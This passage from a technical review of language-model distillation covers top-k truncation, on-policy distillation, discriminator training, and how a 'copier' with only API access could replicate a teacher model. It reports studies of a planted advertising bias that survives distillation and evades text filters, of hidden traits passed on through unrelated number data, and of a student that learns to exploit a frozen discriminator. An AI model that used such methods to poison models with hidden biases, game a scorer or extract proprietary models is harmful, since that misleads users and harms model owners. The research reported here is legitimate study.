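| 12 distinct sampled tokens | 2.35 | 0.2% | 73.2% | 57.5 |
| Full vector | 2.34 | 0.2% | 73.4% | 57.5 |

The top-12 student had by far the worst loss, but the teacher accepted nearly as many of its drafts as the full-vector student's. It also scored higher on the benchmarks than a model trained the ordinary way. Truncation harmed its probabilities much more than its choice of tokens.

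The noise from sampling the teacher does not shrink as the student gets closer to the teacher. *Distillation with Errors* (Zhang and Li, 2026) addresses this by sampling from the difference between the two models' probability vectors. Each draw picks one token to which the student gives too little probability and one to which it gives too much, and shifts probability from the second to the first. The size of the shift is the total variation distance between the vectors, so the noise shrinks as the student improves. At the toy prefix, A and B are the only possible pair, so a single draw gives the exact gradient.

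With eight pairs per position, Zhang and Li's student models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters averaged within 0.2 points of students trained on the exact gradient. The method saves only computation. Finding the differences requires the full vectors of both teacher and student, so someone who can't see the teacher's vector can't use it.

### Why some studies find truncation harmless

Ghita and Desai distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B on reasoning text, rescaling both models' top-k probabilities. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, students trained on full vectors scored 47.4% and those trained on the top 15 tokens scored 47.7%, averaged over three runs each. However, the top-15 students' distributions were further from the teacher's full distribution. Ghita and Desai point out that they always chose the most likely token when generating answers, so errors in the probabilities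 of lower-ranked tokens rarely affected the result.

Their test was also lenient. The student was already a finished model before distillation, and every distilled version scored lower on MMLU-Pro than the original. The experiment shows that truncation did no further harm in a training run that was not improving the score. Anshumann and colleagues' students, by contrast, were trained from scratch and had to learn the whole distribution, including its tail, from the targets.

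Even here, very short lists caused one serious failure, in which students didn't mark the end of their reasoning. Reasoning models write a special marker when they stop reasoning and begin the answer, but it is unlikely at almost every position, so short lists usually omit it. Preliminary Qwen3 students often failed to write the marker until Ghita and Desai added the opening and closing markers to every list. Students from another model family, Nemotron Nano, never became usable when trained on the top 13 or 26 tokens because they didn't close their reasoning. When trained on the top 131, they scored about as well as with full vectors.

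A list of the teacher's most probable tokens can cover nearly all of the probability and still omit an important token. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) cites an extreme case from work by Shen, Chen and Mao on models that call software tools. The teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99% of the probability but included the token that decided the tool call on only 0.4% of the prompts examined.

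Khanbayov and Kurban focus on the loss that rescales both vectors, which ignores how much probability the student puts outside the list. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves the corresponding result for reverse KL. Neither loss corrects the student's total probability on the list if it drifts.

The probability that a student gives to tokens outside the list does drift in practice. Khanbayov and Kurban distilled Llama-3.1-8B into a 1-billion-parameter Llama using the teacher's top 256 tokens. The teacher gave 2.2% of its probability to tokens outside that list. After 500 steps, the top-256 student gave them 7.8%, and a student trained on full vectors gave them 4.7%. Adding the ordinary loss on the text's own next token cut the top-256 student's figure to 5.4%. The drift shrank steadily with longer lists, from 28 percentage points with 16 tokens to 0.5 with 4,096.

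Truncation had a modest effect on overall quality, and not always in the same direction. In the Llama experiment, full vectors gave a perplexity of 11.66 and the top 256 tokens gave 12.15. Full vectors did better than the top 1,024 for three of five pairs of models and worse for both Qwen3 pairs (18.62 against 18.34 in one of them). Choosing a different teacher and student changed the final divergence by a factor of 1.9, while keeping 1,024 tokens instead of 64 changed it by a factor of 1.1.

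Khanbayov and Kurban also predicted that truncation would help when the tail of the teacher's distribution was unreliable, but the prediction failed. In all three settings they tested, the student matched the teacher more closely as the list grew, regardless of the effect on benchmark scores. The reductions in divergence beyond 1,024 tokens were under 1%.

### What laboratories store

Google DeepMind used sampled vectors to train its Gemma 3 open models on up to 14 trillion tokens. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling 256 logits per position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, then setting the target to zero for all other tokens and rescaling the sampled tokens' probabilities to add up to 1. For the previous generation, *Gemma 2* (2024) writes the distillation loss as a sum over every token in the vocabulary.

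This resembles the method of Anshumann and colleagues but may differ from it. The description suggests that each sampled token's target is the teacher's probability, rather than how often the token was drawn. If so, some bias remains. A token with a probability of 0.001 appears at least once in 256 independent draws about 23% of the time, so its target in those cases would have to be more than four times its probability to be right on average.

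DeepSeek used the full vector but stored it in a smaller form. A language model computes its logits by multiplying its final hidden state, a much shorter list of numbers, by a fixed matrix. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes saving the teachers' hidden states and recomputing the logits during training. According to Khanbayov and Kurban's figures, a hidden state for Llama-3.1-8B takes 8,192 bytes per position, while the logits would take about 256,000. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek wanted full vectors because estimates from single tokens made training noisy and unstable.

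Hidden states are useful only with the teacher's final matrix, which an API doesn't supply, and they take more space than a short list of top tokens. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) reports saving the top 64 tokens and one extra category for 310 million positions in 56 gigabytes, or about 180 bytes per position. Most of the published top-k recipes that Khanbayov and Kurban collected keep between 10 and 128 tokens.

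### The probability outside the top 20

How much an API customer loses to a top-20 limit depends on the text. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, measured how much probability the top tokens hold in 12 language models:

| Tokens kept | Share of the probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57–65% |
| 5 | 88–98% |
| 10 | 93–99% |
| 20 | 95–99.7% |

Shapiro and colleagues built their tool to detect false statements, and their models scored existing answers instead of writing new ones. A model is usually less certain about text it didn't write, so these figures may overstate what a copier would miss on text the teacher wrote.

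Next-token probability is more concentrated in reasoning text than in open-ended writing. Ghita and Desai examined 905 million positions in reasoning text and found that Qwen3-4B's top 15 tokens held at least 99% of the probability at 93.4% of those positions. Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, ran 140 open-ended completions and found that at about one position in five, more than 1% of the probability was outside the top 20 tokens. The share outside the top 20 was about a hundred times smaller for multiple-choice answers. This was one developer's small test, but it agrees with Price and colleagues' finding that a model is less certain when it writes a story than when it writes code.

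At a position where the top 20 tokens hold 99% of the probability, a copier who groups all other tokens into one extra category misses only the divergence among those other tokens, which has a weight of 0.01. The missed part is therefore small for mathematics or multiple-choice answers, where a few tokens hold most of the probability, and larger for fiction and conversation, where the probability is more spread out.

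## Experiments in which the teacher scores the student's own text

A student trained on a fixed file of sampled text or probability vectors learns to continue prefixes that someone else wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. On-policy distillation removes this mismatch by having the student write the text and the teacher score it. The method needs only one teacher log-probability per token. In the Qwen team's tests, it raised mathematics scores more than reinforcement learning did, with a tenth of the compute. Someone who can see only the teacher's text can train another model to provide scores in place of the teacher's. Students trained this way have earned better ratings than students trained on the teacher's answers, but they resemble the teacher less in some respects.

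### How errors compound

Suppose a student has a one in a thousand chance, at each token, of writing something the teacher never would. By the thousandth token, 63% of its answers contain at least one such slip. The student then has to continue text unlike any in its training file, which makes another slip more likely. Training on the teacher's full probability vectors doesn't solve the problem, because they cover only the prefixes in the file. Wei and colleagues' small translation students, for example, predicted tokens well after correct prefixes but lost that lead when they continued their own output.

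Imitation learning, which trains robots and other systems to copy an expert, has a standard remedy. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action it would have taken, and the learner trains on those labels. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) applied this to text and called it generalized knowledge distillation (GKD). The student writes an answer, the teacher computes its next-token probabilities at every position of that answer, and the student trains to match them.

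The GKD experiments used a 3-billion-parameter T5, an older Google model, as the teacher and students with 77 to 800 million parameters. Every student had first trained on human-written answers. GKD then improved them 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. These ratios don't show how large the gains were.

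### One log-probability per token

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, trained students on the student's own text with the reverse KL. This divergence is an average over texts the student writes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\sum_t \big(\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The copier can generate the texts $y$ and already knows the student's probabilities $p$, so needs only the teacher's log-probability for each token the student wrote. These log-probabilities are enough for an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL, so evaluator access is sufficient if the API scores text that the customer supplies. The forward KL is an average over the teacher's choices, so at each of the student's prefixes it requires the teacher's next-token probability vector or a fresh sample from it.

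Training treats the teacher's log-probability minus the student's as a reward for each token. At the toy prefix, the teacher is at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1):

| Token the student draws | Reward | Push on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A (60% of draws) | +0.154 | +0.062, −0.046, −0.015 |
| B (30%) | −0.405 | +0.243, −0.284, +0.041 |
| C (10%) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Average | −0.029 | +0.110, −0.113, +0.003 |

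The average reward is −0.029, the negative of the reverse KL, and the average update is the same as the full probability vectors would give for this loss.

The signal is also much less noisy than a token sampled from the teacher. Estimating the gradient to within a tenth of its length takes about 86 draws here, compared with 2,300 when training on the teacher's tokens. For a student at (0.69, 0.21, 0.1), it takes about 180 draws, compared with 230,000. The gap widens because the rewards shrink to zero as the student approaches the teacher.

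An experiment in *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, illustrates how sampling noise can harm a model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on text it had generated. The average gradient is zero at the start of such training, but the model got worse at following instructions at any practical learning rate. They suggest that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution and so pushes the model away from it. If an unchanged copy of the model had scored the text instead, every reward would have been exactly zero at the start.

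The table covers a single position. Each token also affects everything the student writes after it, so the exact gradient for a whole answer credits the token with later rewards too. Thinking Machines Lab left out the later rewards because including them didn't improve its results.

### A teacher with two peaks

Forward and reverse KL lead to different students when the student is too small to match the teacher. Suppose a teacher writes each of two good proofs of a theorem 49.5% of the time, and a muddle of the two the remaining 1%. A small student might be able to learn to write all three equally often, or to write only one of the proofs, but not to write both proofs without the muddle.

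| Student's probabilities (proof 1, muddle, proof 2) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly: 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Committed to proof 1: 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The forward KL heavily penalises the student for giving low probability to text the teacher often writes, so it favours the student that spreads its probability evenly, even though a third of that student's answers are muddles. The reverse KL penalises the student for writing what the teacher rarely writes, so it favours the student that commits to one proof. Gu and colleagues show the same behaviour by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks.

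A student that concentrates on one peak of the teacher's distribution often writes better text but copies the teacher less completely. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, students trained with reverse KL wrote less varied summaries than those trained with forward KL, and the best choice of divergence depended on the task. A student with enough capacity to match the teacher exactly would reach the same minimum with either divergence.

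The reverse KL also caused practical problems. Gu and colleagues found that small students sometimes wrote degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that had a high probability under the teacher. Their summed reward also favoured short answers, to the point that students wrote nothing. They corrected for length, mixed some of the teacher's probabilities into the student's sampling, and computed part of the gradient by summing over the whole vocabulary. The last two fixes need the teacher's full probability vector, so the complete method requires more access to the teacher than the basic estimate does.

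Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. The repeated phrases can still occur, because a teacher can assign high probability to further repetition once it has begun.

### Comparisons with teacher text and reinforcement learning

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) contains the result that made on-policy distillation popular. The Qwen team first trained an 8-billion-parameter student on text from larger teachers. They then continued training from that checkpoint in two separate runs. One used reinforcement learning, which rewards the student's answers without giving it a teacher to imitate. The other used on-policy distillation, which trained the student to match a larger Qwen3 model's logits on text the student had generated. Both runs used only mathematics and programming prompts.

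| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

The team also measured the share of problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. Distillation raised this from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning changed neither. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so each increase is only one extra problem, but the team concludes that distillation expands what the student can explore.

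The cost comparison favours distillation because the stronger teacher already existed. The team also didn't test how much the student would have gained from more of the teacher's text, the comparison that matters most to someone trying to copy the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab estimated that comparison. Its student, Qwen3-8B-Base, solved 60% of AIME 2024 after training on answers to 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. The lab extrapolated from the earlier progress to estimate that training on text alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. The table gives the extra computation for each route, in arithmetic operations.

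| Route from 60% to 70% | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| More teacher text (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation takes one ninth of the compute of training on the teacher's text if that text already exists, and about one thirtieth if the teacher still has to write it. Scoring takes little compute because the teacher can process a whole answer in one pass, while the smaller student does the slow work of writing.

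These ratios depend on an extrapolation, and the two routes also used different teachers. QwQ-32B wrote the text and Qwen3-8B provided the scores, but the researchers calculated the compute as if a 32-billion-parameter model had provided them. Qwen3-8B is a finished model built on the same base as the student, so the two were unusually closely matched. Someone copying a commercial model would rarely have a student so closely related to the teacher.

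In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the original base model. The student matched its teacher in under 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation also used smaller batches and shorter texts, so the researchers estimated that it took 50 to 100 times less computation. A reward for the final answer provides a roughly fixed amount of information however long the answer is, while the teacher's scores provide information at every token. The estimate excludes the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher, so it compares the computation needed to copy a skill with the computation needed to discover it.

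This method can work with very few prompts. In one run, the student wrote 5,120 answers to a single calculus problem, and training on the teacher's scores for those answers brought its AIME 2024 result close to the teacher's. The teacher differed from the student only in having been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. One prompt would hardly be enough to transfer knowledge of many unrelated facts.

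### Replications and failures in 2026

Several developers have adopted the method. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for models that also process images. *Beyond Passive Imitation*, a paper from November 2026, applies on-policy distillation earlier in training, where the student writes continuations of ordinary documents. But Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that the method can fail completely with some teachers.

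The student was the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's text. One teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning. The other was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, also trained on R1's text, which scored slightly higher than JustRL. Distilling from JustRL closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher, but distilling from the larger model did not improve the student.

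Given one correct and one incorrect student answer, the larger teacher still gave the correct one a higher average score about 75% of the time, against 73% for JustRL. Li and colleagues suggest that the 7-billion-parameter model had learned from the same data as the student, which left the student little to learn from it, but they haven't established why its scores failed to produce useful updates. The research group LMSYS (2026) likewise saw little change when it distilled mathematical ability into a Qwen student that was already strong at the task.

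Li and colleagues then reversed the roles, using JustRL as the student and its earlier version as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. When the teacher was instead the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored higher than the student, the student still fell to almost the same level. On-policy distillation moves a student toward the teacher's probabilities on the student's text, even when this makes the student worse at the task.

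Long answers caused a different problem. Letting the teacher take over raised accuracy by 37 percentage points after the student had written 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 points after 16,000. The teacher hadn't trained on the student's errors either, so it also had to continue text unlike its training text. Training worked best with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable late in the run with limits of 10,000 and 15,000.

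Training on the teacher's text first can make some failing runs succeed. When the student and teacher reasoned in very different ways, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the student on 200,000 teacher answers before starting on-policy distillation. This student scored better throughout than one that skipped the fine-tuning. Sampled text therefore brings the student close enough to the teacher here for the teacher's scores to be useful.

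Comparing the student's 4, 16 or 64 most probable tokens worked about as well as scoring only the token the student had drawn. Comparing only the student's single most probable token was worse, because truncation introduces a bias, as it did on Anshumann and colleagues' fixed text. These results come from mathematics only. The blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026) summarises another paper that found the one-token estimate brittle on long outputs.

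When developers use more of the teacher's probability vector, they often select the student's top tokens. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes this version, which needs the teacher's log-probability for each of those tokens. An API that lists only the teacher's top tokens might omit some of the student's.

Ordinary on-policy distillation can also collapse partway through training. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student learning logic puzzles improved, collapsed, and then recovered without reaching its teacher's level. A modified method took the student past the teacher. It also raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 10% to above 41% on AIME 2024 in 150 updates, while reinforcement learning reached about 25%.

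### Replacing the teacher's scores with a discriminator

A copier with only generator access can't look up how probable the teacher finds the student's text. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a Microsoft study, replace the missing probabilities with a learned score. They train a second model, the discriminator, to give a higher score to the teacher's answer than to the student's answer to the same prompt. Its loss is

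$$L_D = -\log\sigma\big(D(y_{\text{teacher}})-D(y_{\text{student}})\big)$$

where $D$ is the score and $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 becomes 50%, and a difference of 2 becomes 88%. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The discriminator keeps training on the student's new answers, so the two models improve together.

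In principle, this score could replace the teacher's log-probabilities. Take two answers, $a$ and $b$, one from each model. The odds that $a$ is the teacher's are $q(a)p(b)$ to $p(a)q(b)$. The loss is lowest when the difference in scores equals the logarithm of those odds, which means

$$D(y) = \log q(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x)+c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. A perfect discriminator would therefore give the same whole-answer reward as on-policy distillation with the reverse KL.

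Ye and colleagues tested real discriminators using GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and its answers to 200,000 chat prompts. GPT-4o wrote reference answers to 500 other prompts and rated each model's answers against them, giving the teacher a score of 51.7.

| Student | Before distillation | Teacher's text | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
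| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Training with the discriminator beat sequence-level distillation for every student, and also on three other sets of prompts. Training on the teacher's text sometimes lowered scores on those sets. With few exceptions, human judges preferred the discriminator-trained students in more than half of the comparisons and the alternatives in less than 30%.

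The 14-billion-parameter student may still lack some of GPT-5-Chat's abilities, even though it scored higher than its teacher. It was only 1.7 points behind before distillation, so this test barely separates the two models. The discriminator-trained student also wrote longer answers, averaging 439 tokens against the teacher's 329, and an automatic judge may reward length. The student trained on text was rated lower, but it was closer to the teacher in answer length, averaging 319 tokens, and shared more short word sequences with it.

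The method also takes more compute than training on text, about 480 GPU-hours for the largest student, because it requires generating eight answers per prompt and training a second model. Both models needed a warm-up on the teacher's answers. Without it, the discriminator gave less useful feedback. When the researchers froze the discriminator, the student learned to exploit it within about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

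A learned score is less informative than real log-probabilities. It gives one number per answer, so it doesn't identify the token where a long derivation went wrong. The discriminator that produces the score also has to learn the difference between the models from samples, and it needs more samples when the models are more similar. If the teacher does something in one answer out of 100,000, a file of 200,000 answers contains about two examples, too few for a discriminator to learn how likely it is.

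The discriminator can't show how the teacher would respond to the student's mistakes, either, because the teacher is never given the student's answers. Other text-only methods do get some feedback on those answers. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists rubrics, which are grading criteria written for each prompt, and scores that the teacher states in words. A copier can learn from such grades whether an answer is good, but not how likely the teacher would have been to write it.

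## What students inherit besides task performance

A distilled student can match its teacher's scores without matching its probabilities. It can also pick up planted advertising, memorised text, and preferences that don't appear in its training text. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether training on generated text or on probability vectors passes on more of these side effects. Most of these experiments also changed something besides the training signal, and in the best-matched comparison the difference was no larger than the noise.

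### Measures of fidelity

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which teacher and student have the same most likely token. It ignores the rest of the probability vector. At the toy prefix, where the teacher's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), students with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) both agree with the teacher that A is most likely, but the KL divergence is 0.027 for the first student and 0.201 for the second.

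The acceptance rate in speculative decoding also uses the whole vector. Under the usual rule, the teacher accepts a drafted token $v$ with probability $\min(1, q(v)/p(v))$, so the average acceptance rate at a prefix is

$$\sum_v \min\big(p(v), q(v)\big) = 1 - \mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

That is 0.9 for the first student and 0.7 for the second.

Calibration measures how well a student's confidence matches how often it is right, so good calibration doesn't show that the student resembles its teacher. A model that always predicted each word at its overall frequency in English would be well calibrated and useless. But if the teacher is well calibrated, a badly calibrated student can't be a faithful copy.

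High agreement with a teacher doesn't prove that a student learned from it. Two unrelated classifiers that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of inputs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues therefore trained a second student on a different teacher and measured how well it agreed with the first teacher. This second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as the student trained on that teacher did.

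Language models show the same effect. In the 100-billion-token run by Anshumann and colleagues, models reached the same loss with or without a teacher. The teacher accepted 65.8% of drafts from the student trained on full probability vectors and 64.6% from the model trained only on web text. Distillation therefore raised agreement by 1.2 points without changing the loss, but most of the agreement came from learning the same language.

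### Matching scores without matching probabilities

Stanton and colleagues worked mainly with image classifiers. They trained students on the teacher's full probabilities, without the true labels, and often gave student and teacher the same architecture so that an exact copy was possible. A small network trained on handwritten digits reached over 99% agreement with its teacher on new images. A larger network trained on CIFAR-100 reached less than 80% agreement, even with extra synthetic images. With little training data, the CIFAR-100 student was more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it didn't copy the teacher exactly.

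The students failed to match their teachers mainly because of optimisation. In a simplified test, a student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the student's starting weights were a blend containing at least 37.5% of the teacher's final weights. Starting from the teacher's initial weights didn't help. These students had the teacher's full probability vector for every training image, so a lack of information about the teacher can't explain the mismatch.

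Students that copy their teachers more closely don't always score better. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students never agreed with teachers of the same architecture 100% of the time, but on small datasets agreement was higher where distillation helped more. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found almost no such relationship in language models. Its students were Qwen2.5 and Llama models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, distilled using generated text, reverse KL and on-policy distillation.

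On six mathematics tests, a student's score had no statistically significant correlation with how closely its written reasoning resembled the teacher's (the correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.01). A benchmark usually checks only the final answer, which a student can reach through different reasoning. These correlations don't separate the three methods, so they can't show whether training on text or on probabilities made students resemble the teacher more closely.

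Considerable errors in the teacher's probabilities can also leave students' scores almost unchanged. When Ramesh and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the teacher's logits, performance fell only slightly, even though an error of that size multiplies or divides a token's odds by 2.7. With a standard deviation of 5, one student's mathematics score fell from 55.9% to 5.9%.

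Perplexity can miss changes in behaviour too. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) adjusted distilled GPT-2 students to prefer more ethical answers. Their measure of that preference improved by 5% to 9%, while perplexity rose by at most 1.6%. A similar decline in the preference could be just as hard to detect from perplexity. Shubham and colleagues suggest that distillation can damage truthfulness and ethical behaviour because the training text contains few relevant examples.

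### Probabilities for tokens the student never saw

A student trained only on text still assigns a nonzero probability to every token at every prefix, because the softmax never outputs exactly zero. Anyone who has the student can compute its probability for any text, including text the teacher would almost never write. How close that probability is to the teacher's depends on how much information the training file contains about the tokens involved.

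A token with probability $p$ is absent from $m$ independent draws with probability $(1-p)^m$. If it is absent from a million draws at similar prefixes, someone copying the model from its sampled text can be 95% confident only that the token's probability is below about three in a million. A token with probability $10^{-7}$ and one with probability $10^{-12}$ would usually both be absent from those draws, although the natural logarithms of their probabilities differ by 11.5.

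If a token never appears in the teacher's samples for a given context, the student's estimate for it depends heavily on the student's earlier training. Each gradient step lowers the token's logit in proportion to the student's current probability for it, so the decreases shrink as the probability falls. The final value therefore depends on where the student started and how long it trained. If each logit could move independently, two absent tokens would keep the order the student originally gave them, even if the teacher ranked them differently.

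Training on the teacher's full probability vector pushes the student's probability for every token toward the teacher's, but the push is tiny for very rare tokens, so the student's probabilities for those tokens can still be far off in relative terms.

No published study appears to have directly measured the probabilities that text-trained students give to rare tokens. Kim and Rush's text-trained translation students had high perplexity on human translations, and students trained on short top-k lists gave too little probability to low-ranked words. But beam search and truncation had removed most of the tail from those students' targets, so neither result shows how accurately a student trained on ordinary samples would estimate rare-token probabilities.

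In a real network, the logits also share weights, so training on one kind of text can change the probability of words that never occur in it. The experiments on hidden preferences below show this.

### Planted advertising

Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, tested whether a bias planted in a teacher reaches its student. They fine-tuned the teacher, Gemma2-9B, on 10,000 examples, 50 of which advertised a fictitious brand called Gibble. They distilled it into two Gemma2-2B students using 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks. One student trained on the teacher's text and the other on the teacher's top 128 logits.

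| Model | Answers with advertising, distillation tasks | Answers with advertising, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (average of three runs) | 69.2% | 5.6% |
| Student, teacher's text | 70.4% | 36.6% |
| Student, top-128 logits | 72.2% | 32.8% |

In a second version, the planted examples all came from one task, summarising product reviews. There, training on logits raised the student's advertising rate by 4.2 points. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that logits probably transmit the bias more effectively, but the result for unseen tasks was in the opposite direction. Repeated runs with text varied by 4.0 points on the distillation tasks, 6.1 on unseen tasks and 7.2 on review summaries, each more than the gap between the two methods.

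Both students differed far more from the teacher than from each other. On unseen tasks, the teacher rarely advertised, while the students did so in about a third of their answers. The likely reason is that the planted examples came from the same kinds of prompts as the distillation set, so both the probabilities and the sampled text came mostly from prompts where the teacher advertised.

The student's starting point also mattered more than whether it was trained on probabilities or text. A text-trained student that started as a raw pretrained model advertised on 50.6% of unseen tasks, compared with 36.6% for one that started as a finished assistant.

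Probabilities might still make a planted bias easier to detect. The brand's name was often among the poisoned teacher's 64 most likely tokens but was never a likely candidate in the clean model. Filters and automatic raters that examined only the text did not reliably catch the advertising.

### Memorised training text

In one count, a student inherited more memorised passages from its teacher's sampled text than from its next-token probabilities. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million web passages of 256 tokens each. They distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and also fine-tuned a model of that size directly on the passages. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly when always choosing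 the most likely next token.

| Model | Passages memorised | Memorised by the teacher but not by the directly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% | 1,955 |
| Trained directly on the passages | 0.17% | none, by definition |
| Student, probability vectors | 0.07% | 18 |
| Student, teacher's text | 0.07% | 50 |

Both students memorised the same share of passages, and most of these were passages the directly trained model had memorised too. But of the passages that the teacher had memorised and the directly trained model had not, the text-trained student inherited 2.7 times as many as the probability-trained student.

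The two students also trained on different text. The vector-trained student saw the original passages, with the temperature set to 2. The text-trained student saw the first 50 tokens of each passage followed by the teacher's most likely continuation. When the teacher had memorised a passage, that continuation was the memorised text, so the student could learn it word for word. For most other passages, the student saw the teacher's continuation instead of the original text.

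This may account for much of the difference. Borkar and colleagues also found that raising the temperature reduced memorisation in the vector-trained student, so a comparison at a temperature of 1 could narrow the gap. They attribute the low overall rate of memorisation to the probability vectors, which let a small student keep its predictions uncertain on difficult text instead of forcing it to predict each recorded token. But the text-trained student did have to predict each recorded token, and it memorised just as little overall, probably because most of the original continuations were no longer in its training file.

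Probabilities can also reveal memorised information that is missing from the student's training data. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) trained teachers to fit a finite set of inputs and labels perfectly, including in a setting with nothing to learn except the individual pairs. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for some of those inputs learned something about the labels of the others. This result contrasts with the count of inherited passages, but it concerns labels in controlled datasets, not long stretches of text.

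### Hidden preferences in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can acquire a teacher's preference from seemingly unrelated data, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher a trait, such as a love of cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student on the numbers and ask it about animals. A typical version, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), uses Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-3-4B as both teacher and student and 10,000 sequences, with any visible reference to the trait filtered out.

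The original explanation depends on a shared starting model. Suppose the student has weights $\theta$ and the teacher is the same model after a small change, at $\theta+\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's logits differ from the student's by roughly $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how each logit responds to each weight. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

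$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at worst at right angles to that direction, even when trained on inputs unrelated to the trait. Similar reasoning applies to cross-entropy, and training on sampled tokens moves the student the same way on average, with added noise.

The argument covers only one step and a small $\Delta$. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that gradient alignment stayed weak but positive throughout training in a small image classifier. Stanton and colleagues found that students gained nothing from sharing their teacher's initial weights, but those teachers had trained from random weights and so had moved far from their starting point.

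*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested distillation from both sampled text and probabilities, mostly on models with 160 million parameters. In the text experiments, students trained on numbers generated by a biased teacher. The table shows how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the median increase among the students that met this test.

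| Teacher and student (Pythia, except the last row) | Runs above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
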